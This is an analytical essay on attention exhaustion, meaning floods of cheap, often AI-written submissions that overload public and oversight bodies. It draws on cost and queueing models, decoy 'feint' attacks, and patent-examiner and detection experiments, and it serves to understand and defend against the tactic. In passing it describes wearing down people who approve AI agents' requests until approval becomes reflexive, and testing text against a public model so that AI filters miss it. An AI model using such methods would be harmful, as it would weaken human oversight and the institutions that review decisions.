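# Exhausting human attention as a tactic against deliberative and oversight bodies

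## What the tactic is, and what it is not

Attention exhaustion is the tactic of sending a body more material than it can properly read, so that it slows down, reviews less carefully, stops taking submissions or loses people. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air pollution authority for much of Southern California, faced this kind of volume in 2025. Its board usually gets only a handful of public comments on an item. Before a June vote on fees for gas furnaces and water heaters, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal, sent through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-assisted platform for advocacy campaigns. At two minutes each, one employee would have needed about seventeen working weeks to read them all. The agency's cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and of the five who answered, three knew nothing about the letters.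 This account comes from *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report based on public records and republished by Government Technology. How much of the text AI wrote remains unclear. The consultant behind the campaign wanted to win the vote, and there is no sign that he set out to tire the staff, but someone else could send the same letters for that purpose.

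Possible targets include deliberative bodies, which decide by hearing and weighing contributions (a legislature, a public consultation, a planning committee), and oversight bodies, which check the conduct or work of others (an ethics board, an auditor, an ombudsman, a safety team inside a company). Each has a limited review capacity, meaning the hours of competent human review available to it in a given period. Each also has an intake channel, such as an email address or web form, through which material reaches reviewers.

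### Where the idea comes from

The starting point is Herbert Simon's 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", whose main passages are reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that the burden of information falls mostly on the recipient, and he urged friends to work out what the New York Times cost them once they included the hours spent reading it. Simon was writing about overloaded managers and had no adversary in mind. But if the burden falls mostly on the reader, a sender can take up much of the reader's time with little effort.

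Legal scholars later identified adversaries who benefit from the overload. Wagner (2010) argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American rule-making rewards participants for sending regulators too much information. She used the term "information capture" for using that excess to gain control over a regulator's decisions. The participants she described were well-resourced insiders with lawyers and consultants, because large amounts of technical material were expensive to write in 2010.

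Work on censorship reached a similar conclusion. In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), Wu argued that listeners' attention had become scarcer than speech, so governments could silence critics by drowning them out, which he called flooding, or "reverse censorship". In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, the political scientist Margaret Roberts described how governments use large numbers of people or bots to fill social media with distracting posts. She said this works because most internet users are impatient, so a small change in how easily they can reach something has a large effect on what they read. Rebecca Tushnet, replying to Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agreed that pamphleteers could get lost in a crowd but doubted that his ideas about the speech environment were new.

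A board with a legal duty to consider what it receives is in one respect an easier target than the general public Wu and Roberts wrote about, because it cannot ignore material as the public can. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the first months after ChatGPT's release, applied this point to US federal agencies, which must consider and respond to all significant comments on a proposed rule. Agencies use software to group comments with similar wording. A language model can express one objection in thousands of different ways, so the software fails to group the comments and staff have to sort them themselves. The essay warned that this could appeal to advocates "looking to gum up the works".

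### The threat model

The attacker can be anyone who benefits when the body works badly, such as a company that would have to comply with a pending rule, a person under investigation, or a foreign government that wants a rival's institutions to look incompetent. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, gives the example of a malicious actor who files freedom-of-information requests in bulk to overwhelm agencies. Such an attacker may break no law, since they may have every right to make each request.

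The tactic most obviously attacks reading time, but it can also wear down reviewers' willingness to serve, especially where they are volunteers or could earn more elsewhere. It can also weaken the shared belief that a submission will get a fair hearing. Brookings applied the game theory concept of a pooling equilibrium to this loss of trust. If officials can no longer tell valid comments from malicious ones, they may come to suspect all of them and give every comment less weight. Honest participants then lose influence even though nobody has refuted them.

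An attacker can exhaust reviewers by raising the number of items or the per-item load, which is the reviewer time that one submission takes at the depth the body requires. Ten thousand short letters will do it, and so may fifty long ones with dense citations that somebody has to check. Length also makes the substance of a submission harder to find. An official at Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information, a small appeals body, complained that AI-written appeals could run so long that staff risked missing or misreading the actual complaint, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

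The tactic can succeed in four ways, which suit different attackers. Delay suits someone who profits from the default outcome, which is what happens if the review is late or never done. For example, if an old rule stays in force until the agency has answered every significant comment on its replacement, each extra month the agency spends answering is worth money to the firms that prefer the old rule.

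When an attacker overloads a body that has a fixed deadline, the review becomes shallower. The body cannot slow down, so it spends less time on each item and may pass something it would otherwise have caught. An outsider would see only that it still meets its deadlines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same decline in people who supervise AI agents, where repeated requests for approval wear down scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex, and this can go on unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

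Driving people out takes longer and is harder to reverse. Each experienced reviewer who leaves reduces the body's capacity, so a smaller flood can work next time. Wu recounts how the writer Lindy West quit Twitter after years of harassment, which she took to mean "we'll stop when you're gone". Abuse drove her out more than volume did, so her case illustrates the aim better than it shows how well reading load alone achieves it.

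In the last form, the body closes a channel through which it receives submissions. The Irish office stopped taking appeals by email and now accepts them only through its website or by post. No attacker was involved, and one official admitted that the office had not yet seen many such appeals. An attacker who forced a closure would gain most if he had another way to reach officials. For example, a company whose lobbyists meet officials in person loses little when the public's channel closes.

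### The premises, in order

The argument for taking the tactic seriously depends on five claims. If any of them is false for a particular body, the tactic poses little threat to that body.

1. Review needs scarce human time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, presuppose reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Machine reading puts pressure on this premise, because current models sort and summarise long documents well. It holds best where the law, or the point of the exercise, requires that an accountable person has done the judging. Models of cost and capacity show how quickly the hours run out, and the record of defences shows how many of them software can save.

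2. AI makes plausible volume cheap. A columnist in Computer Weekly reckoned that an AI agent could have written and submitted his council tax appeal for one click and about 12p. The surges in submissions since 2022 bear on this premise, though they cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves demand. The price of the text is also not always the price of sending it: an appeal to the Irish commissioner carries a €50 fee.

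3. Worthless items still consume time. A reader usually has to open a submission and follow it some way before knowing that it is empty. The premise fails where a body can discard items in bulk, as it can with identical form letters. Experiments that time reviewers can test it, as can the working records of offices that have gone through a flood.

4. Overloaded bodies get worse. The British civic technology charity mySociety, in mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), lists slowing down, collapsing and rationing access as the likely responses of a system with more demand than it can meet. Experiments on people reviewing under load are the most direct evidence here. Surges that nobody planned also count, since a tired reader is equally tired whatever the sender had in mind.

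5. Someone can gain from that, and knows it. Only the record of deliberate campaigns can support this claim, and for AI-written floods it is so far the thinnest part of the case: among the 84 surges collected by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, only a few involved organised hostile campaigns.

### Neighbouring notions

Unlike disinformation, which works only if somebody believes it, attention exhaustion can succeed when every sentence is true, or when every reader dismisses the text as rubbish, provided they had to read it to find out. Much early writing about language models and public comment was concerned with belief. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), for instance, named comment processes as a route by which generated text might sway policymakers and local officials. The two tactics overlap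 when falsehoods work by wearing people out. Wu cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the Turkish government, which in her account spread so much mixed truth and falsehood that people gave up trying to find out what was true.

Astroturfing means faking the appearance of broad public support or opposition, and it works only if someone counts how many people are on each side. Elected board members may well do so. Federal agencies, as Brookings notes, are generally not supposed to treat comments as a poll, since the law directs them to look for substance and technical information. A fake crowd therefore has little formal influence over an agency, but the agency still has to deal with it.

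The tactic most closely resembles a denial-of-service attack, a comparison with a long history in security research. In such an attack on a machine, the attacker sends so many requests that legitimate users cannot get through. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) applies the idea to people. Its example is a control-room operator who faces a stream of alerts, some from real attacks and many from feints. The alerts do not reveal which are which, and the operator's accuracy depends on how long they can look at each one without distraction. In the paper's model, the feints serve as cover for a real attack. A flood aimed at a planning board does not need to conceal anything, because taking up the board's time can be the attacker's entire aim.

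Protecting a computer system also does little for the people who have to read what it receives. Regulations.gov, which most American agencies use to take comments, has a test to keep bots off its web form and caps automated submissions at 500 an hour. Brookings judged the site fairly robust for these reasons. Yet an official who spends five minutes on each comment would need about 42 hours to read the automated submissions the cap allows in one hour. Looser uses of the analogy involve no attacker. DSHR's Blog (2026), for example, likens the AI output now filling scholarly publishing to a distributed denial-of-service attack, although most of the people submitting it presumably just want to publish.

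Sludge is the reverse of this tactic, because the institution exhausts citizens. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines it as excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork, that costs people time or money and may keep them from things they are entitled to. Sludge and floods can each lead to the other. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, complains that the European Commission often ignores his requests for documents for months or years, and says he is building an AI agent to file them for him. Officials may experience the agent's requests as a flood, but unlike an attacker, Beckett would be happy if they answered at once.

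Most of what public bodies have faced since 2022 is incidental overload, produced by many people acting for their own reasons. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe the pattern in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, a 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. Institutions had relied on the effort of writing to keep volume down, and when that effort disappeared, the people receiving the text could not keep up. Their lead example is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which closed to submissions in 2023 and later reopened, saying it could separate human from machine-written stories well enough. The senders had mostly pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and submitted the output, which suggests they were hoping for publication. Schneier and Sanders object to fraud, such as a lobbyist passing off generated letters as the opinions of many individuals. They do not want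 to discourage all AI-assisted writing, because wealthy people have always been able to hire writers and AI extends that help to everyone else.

Intent matters in practice because honest senders and attackers respond differently to the same measure. A clearer form or a published word limit may be enough for people who want an answer, but an attacker will look for a way around it.

### Two hard cases

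Suppose 50,000 real people, urged on by a campaign group, each send a planning committee a letter about the same housing scheme, and the committee takes four months longer than planned. One way to distinguish this from an attack is to imagine that the committee could read everything instantly and without effort. The letter writers would lose nothing and would probably be pleased, but an attacker whose aim was delay would fail. By that test, the campaign is legitimate participation that incidentally overloaded the committee, even if every writer used AI to improve the prose.

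A sincere letter campaign becomes attention exhaustion if its organisers have the letters reworded in 50,000 ways so that staff cannot group them, and do it to push the decision past an election. The writers are still sincere, but the organisers are using their letters to exhaust the committee's attention. The committee could hardly tell this campaign from an ordinary one by looking at its inbox, so it has reason to manage the load it accepts rather than try to judge motives.

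The other hard case is a faked campaign that delays a rule although its organizers wanted only to sway the decision. This is astroturfing with delay as a by-product. Even if officials could read every comment instantly, the campaign would lose none of its influence so long as the fakes went undetected, because officials would still see a false majority. Such a case is evidence that generated volume can burden a body, but not that anyone set out to exhaust one. The same caution applies to the fake comments on net neutrality that the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017, and to the Southern California emails. The air board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five, and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, although a federal prosecutor had also threatened a legal challenge and many opponents turned up in person. If the emails did matter,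 it was because board members took them for public opinion. A campaigner who noticed how much staff time such a campaign took up, and ran the next one for that reason, would be using the exhaustion tactic even if the letters were identical.

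## Cost and capacity models of a flood

### The price of sending and the price of reading

Spam is the best-documented case of messages that cost far more to receive than to send. In spring 2008 computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email, and followed one of its campaigns for an online pharmacy. Over 26 days the part of the network they could observe sent almost 350 million messages. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, some 10,500 people clicked through to the site, and 28 tried to buy something, for a total of about $2,700. The going rate for sending spam was reportedly a little under $80 per million messages, so anyone paying that rate would have spent more than $25,000 to bring in that $2,700. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid nobody for delivery.

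At $80 per million, a spam message costs its sender less than a hundredth of a cent. A recipient who earns $20 an hour and takes two seconds to delete it loses about a cent's worth of time, over a hundred times as much. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. They added that the harm would have been much larger if firms had not invested in filters.

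A flood aimed at a public body puts the whole burden on a handful of reviewers, whereas spam takes a few seconds from each of millions of people. A spammer also gains nothing from the time he wastes. He needs sales, and if he gets only 28 customers from 350 million messages, a modest improvement in filtering could ruin him. An attacker who wants delay needs no customers, because the wasted time itself serves his purpose.

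### A board with fifty hours to spare

For example, a review board whose ten members each give 20 hours a month has a monthly review capacity of 200 hours. If it receives 300 genuine items in an ordinary month and each takes half an hour, reviewing them takes 150 hours and leaves 50 hours of slack.

An attacker now sends 200 extra items a month that look genuine enough to need a full reading. They add 100 hours of work, which brings the board's total to 250 hours, and it falls behind by 50 hours every month. A Computer Weekly columnist estimated that a machine-written council tax appeal costs 12p. At that price, the extra items cost the attacker £24 a month.

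If the reviewers can recognise and dismiss each extra item in three minutes, 200 of them take only ten hours and the board copes. To use up the board's spare time, the attacker then needs 1,000 items a month instead of 100 convincing ones, but this still costs only £120.

Naito puts the constraint behind this arithmetic in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to review each item, and C is the total review time available. In an ordinary month, a board with a capacity of 200 hours receives 300 items that take half an hour each, so its workload (V × L) is 150 hours. During a flood it receives 500 items, which need 250 hours, so its capacity covers only 80% of the work. The board must either leave a fifth of the items unread or spend 24 minutes on each instead of 30. Reviewers tend to be more lenient when they have less time per item, as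 patent examiners are.

If the board has a fixed deadline and anything unread by then goes through, a flood lets more flawed items pass. Suppose one genuine item in ten has a serious flaw, and a full review catches nine flaws out of ten. In an ordinary month 30 items are flawed, and the board catches 27 and misses 3. During the flood it reads about 24 of the 30, catches 21 or 22 and misses 8 or 9, nearly three times as many as usual. Naito points out that institutions can respond only to the errors they find, and in this example the board finds fewer than before.

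### Growth that outruns hiring

Naito's main result concerns steady growth. He supposes that the total load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage g every year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, because institutions hire and train people a few at a time. Load then overtakes capacity in finite time, however much room there was at the start. The number of years this takes, t, is the solution of

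(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

Here s is initial capacity divided by initial load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the original capacity. The left side grows exponentially and the right side only linearly, so the left side must eventually exceed the right. If the body hires nobody, the equation reduces to t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g).

For the board, s is 200/150, or 1.33. If its load grows by 30% a year and it hires nobody, it runs out of hours after about 1.1 years. If it hires one extra reviewer every year, it runs out after 1.7 years. Doubling the board to twenty members at the start, Naito's own example, delays the shortfall by ln(2) / ln(1.3), or 2.6 years, and doubling it again to forty adds only another 2.6. A permanent 95% cut in the load delays the shortfall by 11.4 years.

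The workload can grow without a rise in the number of submissions if each one takes longer to process. If 10% more items arrive each year and each takes 18% longer than the year before, the workload grows by about 30% a year. A limit on submissions alone can therefore leave a body with fewer files that each take much longer to process.

Naito concludes from these formulas that slowing the growth of load does more than adding capacity, and proposes a cap on the load admitted to review. The conclusion depends on how busy the body already is. If the growth of the board's load fell from 30% to 15%, the board would run out of hours after 2.1 years instead of 1.1. Doubling its membership instead would give it 3.7 years. At these rates, halving growth helps more than doubling capacity only if a body starts out using less than about 45% of its hours. Many overstretched offices are well past that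 point, and for them adding reviewers is the better first step.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. His simulations assume that the number of items grows by 10% to 27% a year and the load per item by 10% to 40%. None of these rates comes from an institution's records, and he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for the second range. Under these assumptions, a body that relies on adding reviewers and giving them better tools runs out of capacity after a median of five years. The result also depends on the growth continuing. At 30% a year, load would reach 190 times its starting level after two decades, and it seems at least as likely that submissions level off once everyone who wants AI help has it.

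The growth result is thus a reason to worry about a long trend more than about deliberate attacks. An attacker can send in one month what a trend would take years to produce, so a body's ability to withstand an attack depends on its slack.

### Why waiting times rise before the hours run out

A body can develop long delays even when it has more reviewing hours than its average workload requires, because work arrives unevenly. In a quiet week some reviewers have nothing to read, and the body can't save their unused hours for later. In a busy week items pile up, and the body can clear the backlog only with its spare hours. The fewer spare hours it has, the longer each backlog lasts and the more likely another busy week is to arrive before it clears.

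The simplest model in queueing theory treats the body as a single reader who takes items in order, with random arrivals and random reading times. The average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (M − V) months, where M is the most items the body could complete in a month and V is the number that arrive. The board can complete 400 half-hour items a month. For comparison, the table includes a panel that also has 200 hours a month but can complete only four cases, because each takes 50 hours.

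| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, board with half-hour items | Average wait, panel with 50-hour cases |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 90% | 18 hours | 2.5 months |
| 95% | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 99% | 7.5 days | 25 months |

In both columns the wait at 99% is 25 times the wait at 75%. But the board would hardly notice the delay until it was almost full, while the panel is slow even at 75%. About one additional case every two months would take the panel from 75% to 90%. Bodies that hear a few large cases are therefore the ones that a small number of extra filings can delay by months.

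The table overstates what a short flood would do because it gives long-run averages, and a queue close to capacity can take years to settle at its average. Real boards also have several readers and can move urgent items forward if they can tell which are urgent.

Once load exceeds capacity, the calculation no longer depends on chance, and the backlog grows each month by the hours of work that arrive minus the hours the body has. After six months of the £24 flood, which cost the attacker £144 in total, the board is 300 hours behind. Naito uses Little's law, a standard result, to calculate the expected wait as the backlog divided by the rate at which the body works through it. For the board that is 300 / 200, or 1.5 months, so a newly arrived item waits about six weeks. If the attacker then stops, the board has only its usual 50 hours of slack a month to clear the backlog, so it needs another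 six months to catch up and is slowed for a year in all.

### What each resignation does

Those sums assume that all ten reviewers stay. In an ordinary month each reviewer works 15 hours. If they try to clear everything during the flood, each has to work 25 hours, which is 5 more than they agreed to. After one resignation the remaining nine have to work nearly 28 hours each, after two the other eight have to work about 31, and after three the other seven have to work almost 36. Reviewers differ in how much extra work they will tolerate, so one resignation can push the next person past their limit.

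Resignations also reduce the number of items an attacker needs for the next flood. With ten members, the board has 50 hours of slack, which 100 convincing items would use up. With nine members it takes 60 items, and with eight it takes 20. When a third member leaves, capacity drops to 140 hours, which is less than the genuine workload of 150. The board then falls further behind every month until it finds a replacement, even if the attacker sends nothing more.

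This arithmetic cannot show whether people resign under such loads or quietly start skimming instead, which would keep the board's membership intact but make its reviews less thorough.

### Feints that hide a real attack

So far the attacker has wanted delay or exhaustion for its own sake. In Huang and Zhu's model of "informational denial of service", the attacker instead sends feints to a control-room operator to hide a real attack. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), named after the system it proposes for managing operators' attention, gives a fuller version of the model. In that version, each alert carries a rough label, such as its source and how critical it seems.

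Huang and Zhu assume that an operator inspects one alert at a time and that each inspection needs a certain amount of concentrated time. In their model, alerts that arrive during an inspection raise his stress. A little stress does no harm, but beyond some number of new alerts he works less efficiently and needs more time to finish an inspection. He may also abandon an unfinished alert for a new one that looks more urgent, though he becomes reluctant to switch once he has spent a lot of time on the old one. A response has no value once the attack has done its damage.

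The model gives the probability that an alert gets an incomplete inspection and the losses that incomplete inspections cause over time. The probability has an exact formula if the operator switches to every new alert as it arrives. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average rate of b per second, each needs d seconds of inspection, and the operator always reaches a verdict if he has the time. His chance of finishing an alert before the next one interrupts him is e^(−b × d). If alerts come every 15 seconds on average and each takes 15 seconds to inspect, he finishes 37% of them. If the attacker doubles either the rate or the inspection time, the operator finishes only 14%. Only the product of b and d matters, much as in Naito's V × L, so an attacker can raise whichever is easier.

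They propose hiding some alerts so that the operator can concentrate. In the same example, suppressing the next three alerts whenever he starts an inspection raises his chance of finishing it from 37% to 98%. But three alerts then go uninspected for every one he inspects, and any of them might be real. In their simulations, software that learned when to suppress alerts cut the expected loss from an attack by up to 20%.

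The simulations also gave the attacker a fixed budget. When a feint cost a tenth as much as a real attack, a higher share of feints always did more harm, and suppressing alerts no longer helped once feints made up more than 80% of the total. When a feint cost half as much, the most harmful mixture was about half feints and half real attacks. A machine-written decoy application costs pennies, so an attack on a review board is much closer to the first case.

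Huang and Zhu simulated the operator instead of testing people, chose arrival and inspection times with the help of earlier literature, and based the costs on analysts' salaries and estimated losses. They took the link between stress and efficiency from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological generalisation from 1908. The 20% figure therefore describes their simulation and is no guide to how a real control room would perform. Their assumptions about interruption also fit a control room, where alerts expire in seconds, better than a committee whose members read from a pile at home.

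The idea of cover does apply to a committee with a deadline. Suppose a company wants the example board to pass one bad application, and any application still unread at the end of the month is approved automatically. If the board reads in random order, adding 200 convincing decoys gives the bad application a 20% chance of going unread. Adding 500, which costs £60, raises the chance to 50%.

### Six conditions of exposure

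Under these models, six conditions appear to expose a body to the tactic. Conditions 1 to 4 determine whether a flood can overload the body, and conditions 5 and 6 determine whether anyone would gain by trying.

1. The intake channel is open. Anyone can then raise V at will. Naito contrasts this with a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI to help with diagnosis. The hospital controls its own caseload, so the volume of AI output cannot run away from the people who check it.

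2. The body has a duty to answer each item. A body that may read a sample of its post, or ignore it, decides its own workload. Naito counts the response as a separate part of per-item load, on top of working out what kind of claim a passage makes and judging it. Drafting a reasoned rejection takes time even when the weakness of a submission is obvious.

3. There is no cheap or mechanical way to dismiss items. In the worked example, the difference between three minutes and thirty changed the size of the necessary flood tenfold. A form that software can check for missing fields is much safer than a free-text objection that may have a good point on page nine.

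4. Reviewers are few and hard to replace. A small board loses a large share of its capacity with each resignation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add a longer-term worry: people become experts by doing routine work, so if machines take over the entry-level jobs, fewer people will later be qualified to review anything.

5. The default outcome favours the attacker. If nobody benefits from a late or missing review, a flood is mere vandalism.

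6. Senders bear no cost and nobody can identify them. If sending is free, the attacker pays only for the text, and if he is anonymous, the body can neither limit how much he sends nor hold him responsible for it.

The fifth condition can work in opposite directions. In many places a developer may not build until the planning committee has decided. A neighbour or competitor who wants to stop the project therefore has a reason to flood the committee with objections, since he gains from every month of delay and may win outright if the developer's financing runs out. If the law instead treats an application as approved when the committee has not decided within 60 days, delay hurts the objector and helps the developer, who can file dozens of other applications to keep the committee from reviewing a weak one in time. Changing the default outcome therefore changes who has a motive to attack. It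 removes the motive only where a late review leaves every likely attacker no better off, which is hard to arrange when the parties want opposite things. An attacker who wants the body to look incompetent has a motive under either rule.

The sixth condition matters most when the attacker's gain is modest. The Irish environmental commissioner's €50 fee, applied to 200 appeals a month, would raise the cost of a flood from £24 to €10,000. That is enough to stop a crank or someone with a grudge, but not a company that stands to gain a million from a month's delay. Such a company is probably deterred more by the risk that someone will trace the appeals back to it, and a fee paid from a verifiable account makes them easier to trace.

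### If machines do the reading

The main objection to all of these models is that AI makes reading less work, as well as writing. Current language models can summarise long submissions, group those that make the same argument and pick out the few that raise something new. If such tools reduce the work of reviewing each submission, the board's problem may shrink as fast as the attacker's costs.

The worked example supports part of this. Suppose the board's software prepares every item so well that a reviewer needs three minutes instead of thirty. The 300 genuine items now take 15 hours, leaving 185 hours of slack. An attacker needs 3,700 extra items to use that up, where 100 were enough before. That is a large improvement, but 3,700 items at 12p each cost £444, which a company with a stake in the outcome could easily afford. As long as each item takes some human time, enough items will overwhelm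 the board. If the software can reject worthless items with no human involvement, volume stops mattering, because a filter can reject a million items almost as easily as a thousand.

Faster reading does better against steady growth. A single tenfold gain offsets 8.8 years of 30% annual growth. Under Naito's formulas, load never overtakes capacity if reading tools improve each year as fast as the load grows. Naito avoids this conclusion by assuming a limit on how much AI assistance can raise a reviewer's output. That assumption is plausible where a person must still read the submission, but much less plausible where the person only has to read a summary.

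Email filtering is the best evidence for the objection. When the researchers who had infiltrated the Storm botnet sent its pharmacy spam to test accounts, Gmail let fewer than one in ten thousand messages into the inbox and Hotmail let through none. But filtering email is easier than filtering submissions to a planning office would be, because spam has to advertise something, which makes it easier to recognize, and nobody has a legal right to have their email read. Losing a genuine email is usually a minor annoyance, but if a planning office discards a genuine submission, a court may overturn its decision.

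Naito replies to the objection that where a person must answer for a decision, a machine's verdict needs checking too, and someone who approves it unchecked is certifying a review that never took place. This is right for decisions that the law assigns to a named official, or where each applicant is entitled to have a person consider the case. It doesn't hold in general, because managers already answer for work they have not personally inspected by checking samples of it. The board could have its members reread 100 randomly chosen rejections a month, which would take 50 hours whether the filter had rejected a thousand items or a million. If they found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the filter's rejections were wrong. Whether 3% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does.

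The other reply is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of producing work with AI is falling quickly, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two share blind spots. Two independent checkers who each miss one flaw in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but two copies of the same model may well miss the same one in ten. An attacker can exploit this by testing text on a publicly available model and sending only what gets past it. Checking a sample of the filter's rejections would not reveal the problem, because the text that fooled the filter was accepted. Catalini and colleagues offer an economic theory and do not measure how strongly such errors correlate. They also expect that investment in better tools for human verifiers can close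 much of the gap.

Whether machine reading can protect a body from a flood depends on the body's job. It should help where the body wants to know what arguments people are making, where wrongly discarding a submission does little harm and the sender can resubmit it, and where the body owes nobody an individual answer. A consultation on a new park comes close to meeting these conditions. The objections to machine reading are stronger where one overlooked submission can change the outcome, where the law requires a person to have weighed it, or where the attacker can test submissions against the same model beforehand. Appeal tribunals and panels that approve dangerous experiments are in this position. AI can help them sort papers and find passages quickly, but the hours members can spend judging still limit how much they can handle.

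## Experiments on overloaded reviewers and on participants who meet machine text

### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

The calculation of a flood's effect assumes that people review an item less well when they have less time for it. The best evidence for this comes from the US patent office, which cuts its examiners' hours per application each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used those cuts to study how the same person's work changes when they have less time for the same job.

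A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application, often spread over several years, reading it, searching earlier patents and publications, writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that an application is sound, so she must grant it unless she can give a reason to refuse it. The patent office allows more hours in complicated fields and cuts the allotted time by 10% to 15% with each promotion, so an examiner at the top of the scale has about half as much time as one near the bottom.

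The researchers collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and obtained staff rosters through freedom of information requests. Their main analysis covers about 1.16 million applications and 9,000 examiners, who granted 68% of them. The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. Its last two columns cover all fields and give the rise in the grant rate, in percentage points, compared with when the same examiners were at the lowest grade shown.

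| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate | Rise after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners also searched less as their hours shrank. On average, they had themselves found 55% of the references to earlier work listed in a patent, and that share fell by 2 to 5 percentage points from the lowest grade to the highest. They also relied less on refusals for obviousness, which reject an invention as too small a step beyond what people already know. These refusals take the longest to prepare because the examiner may have to combine evidence from several earlier documents.

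To judge whether the extra patents were worse, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Overall, 44% of the inventions won approval from both offices, but the rate was 7 points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for those from GS-7 examiners. If examiners grant more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents must be below average. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that foreign approval is a rough measure of quality, and it can't identify which patents were invalid.

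This was close to a true experiment, although the office did not promote examiners at random. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not receive easier ones. The researchers checked two features that an examiner cannot influence, the size of the applicant and whether it had already filed abroad, and found that neither changed much with promotion. They also compared each examiner with herself, so the promotion of naturally lenient examiners cannot explain the result.

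The most persuasive evidence is that an examiner's grant rate jumps when she is promoted and then drifts down while she stays in the same grade. If examiners grew laxer with age, the rate would keep rising between promotions. Pay cannot explain the pattern either, because grant rates do not climb when examiners get pay rises within a grade, which leave their hours unchanged.

Looser supervision is harder to rule out, since examiners gain the right to sign decisions alone at the last two promotions. Grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which brought no such right, though supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks by then. The researchers' other argument, that examiners avoiding work would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness refusals, is weaker. Such examiners might well drop those refusals first because they take the most work.

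The size of the effect suggests what a moderate flood would do. The example board from the cost models had to cut its reading time by a fifth, from 30 minutes to 24. Moving from GS-11 to GS-13 also reduces an examiner's hours by about a fifth, and the grant rate rose by 3 to 7 points over that range. That is a loss of scrutiny but far from a collapse. The direction of the error probably depends on the default outcome. Patent examiners grant too much because they must give reasons for a refusal. If a body can refuse without giving reasons, the same pressure might lead it to turn down good applications.

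The drift within grades also suggests that the damage may fade with time. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for more than eight years had a grant rate over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade, perhaps because they had learned to do more in the time they had. A surge that lasts three months gives reviewers little chance to adapt in this way. But the patent office's cuts to examination time were planned, permanent and accompanied by a pay rise, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to a sudden surge that someone deliberately inflicts on them.

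### Rare flaws among many sound items

A flood of applications can affect reviewers' expectations as well as their time. If an attacker surrounds one bad application with hundreds of harmless ones, reviewers get used to finding nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied this effect by asking people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other laboratories have replicated the result many times.

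People miss very rare targets even more often. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players caught 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether experts make the same mistake at work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, under invented names, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Half showed a cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests, and the researchers added the cases so slowly that cancers still made up about 1% of what the service read. Six of the radiologists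 later read all 100 in one laboratory session, so half the cases they saw there were cancers. The service had missed 30% of the cancers during normal work, while the six radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

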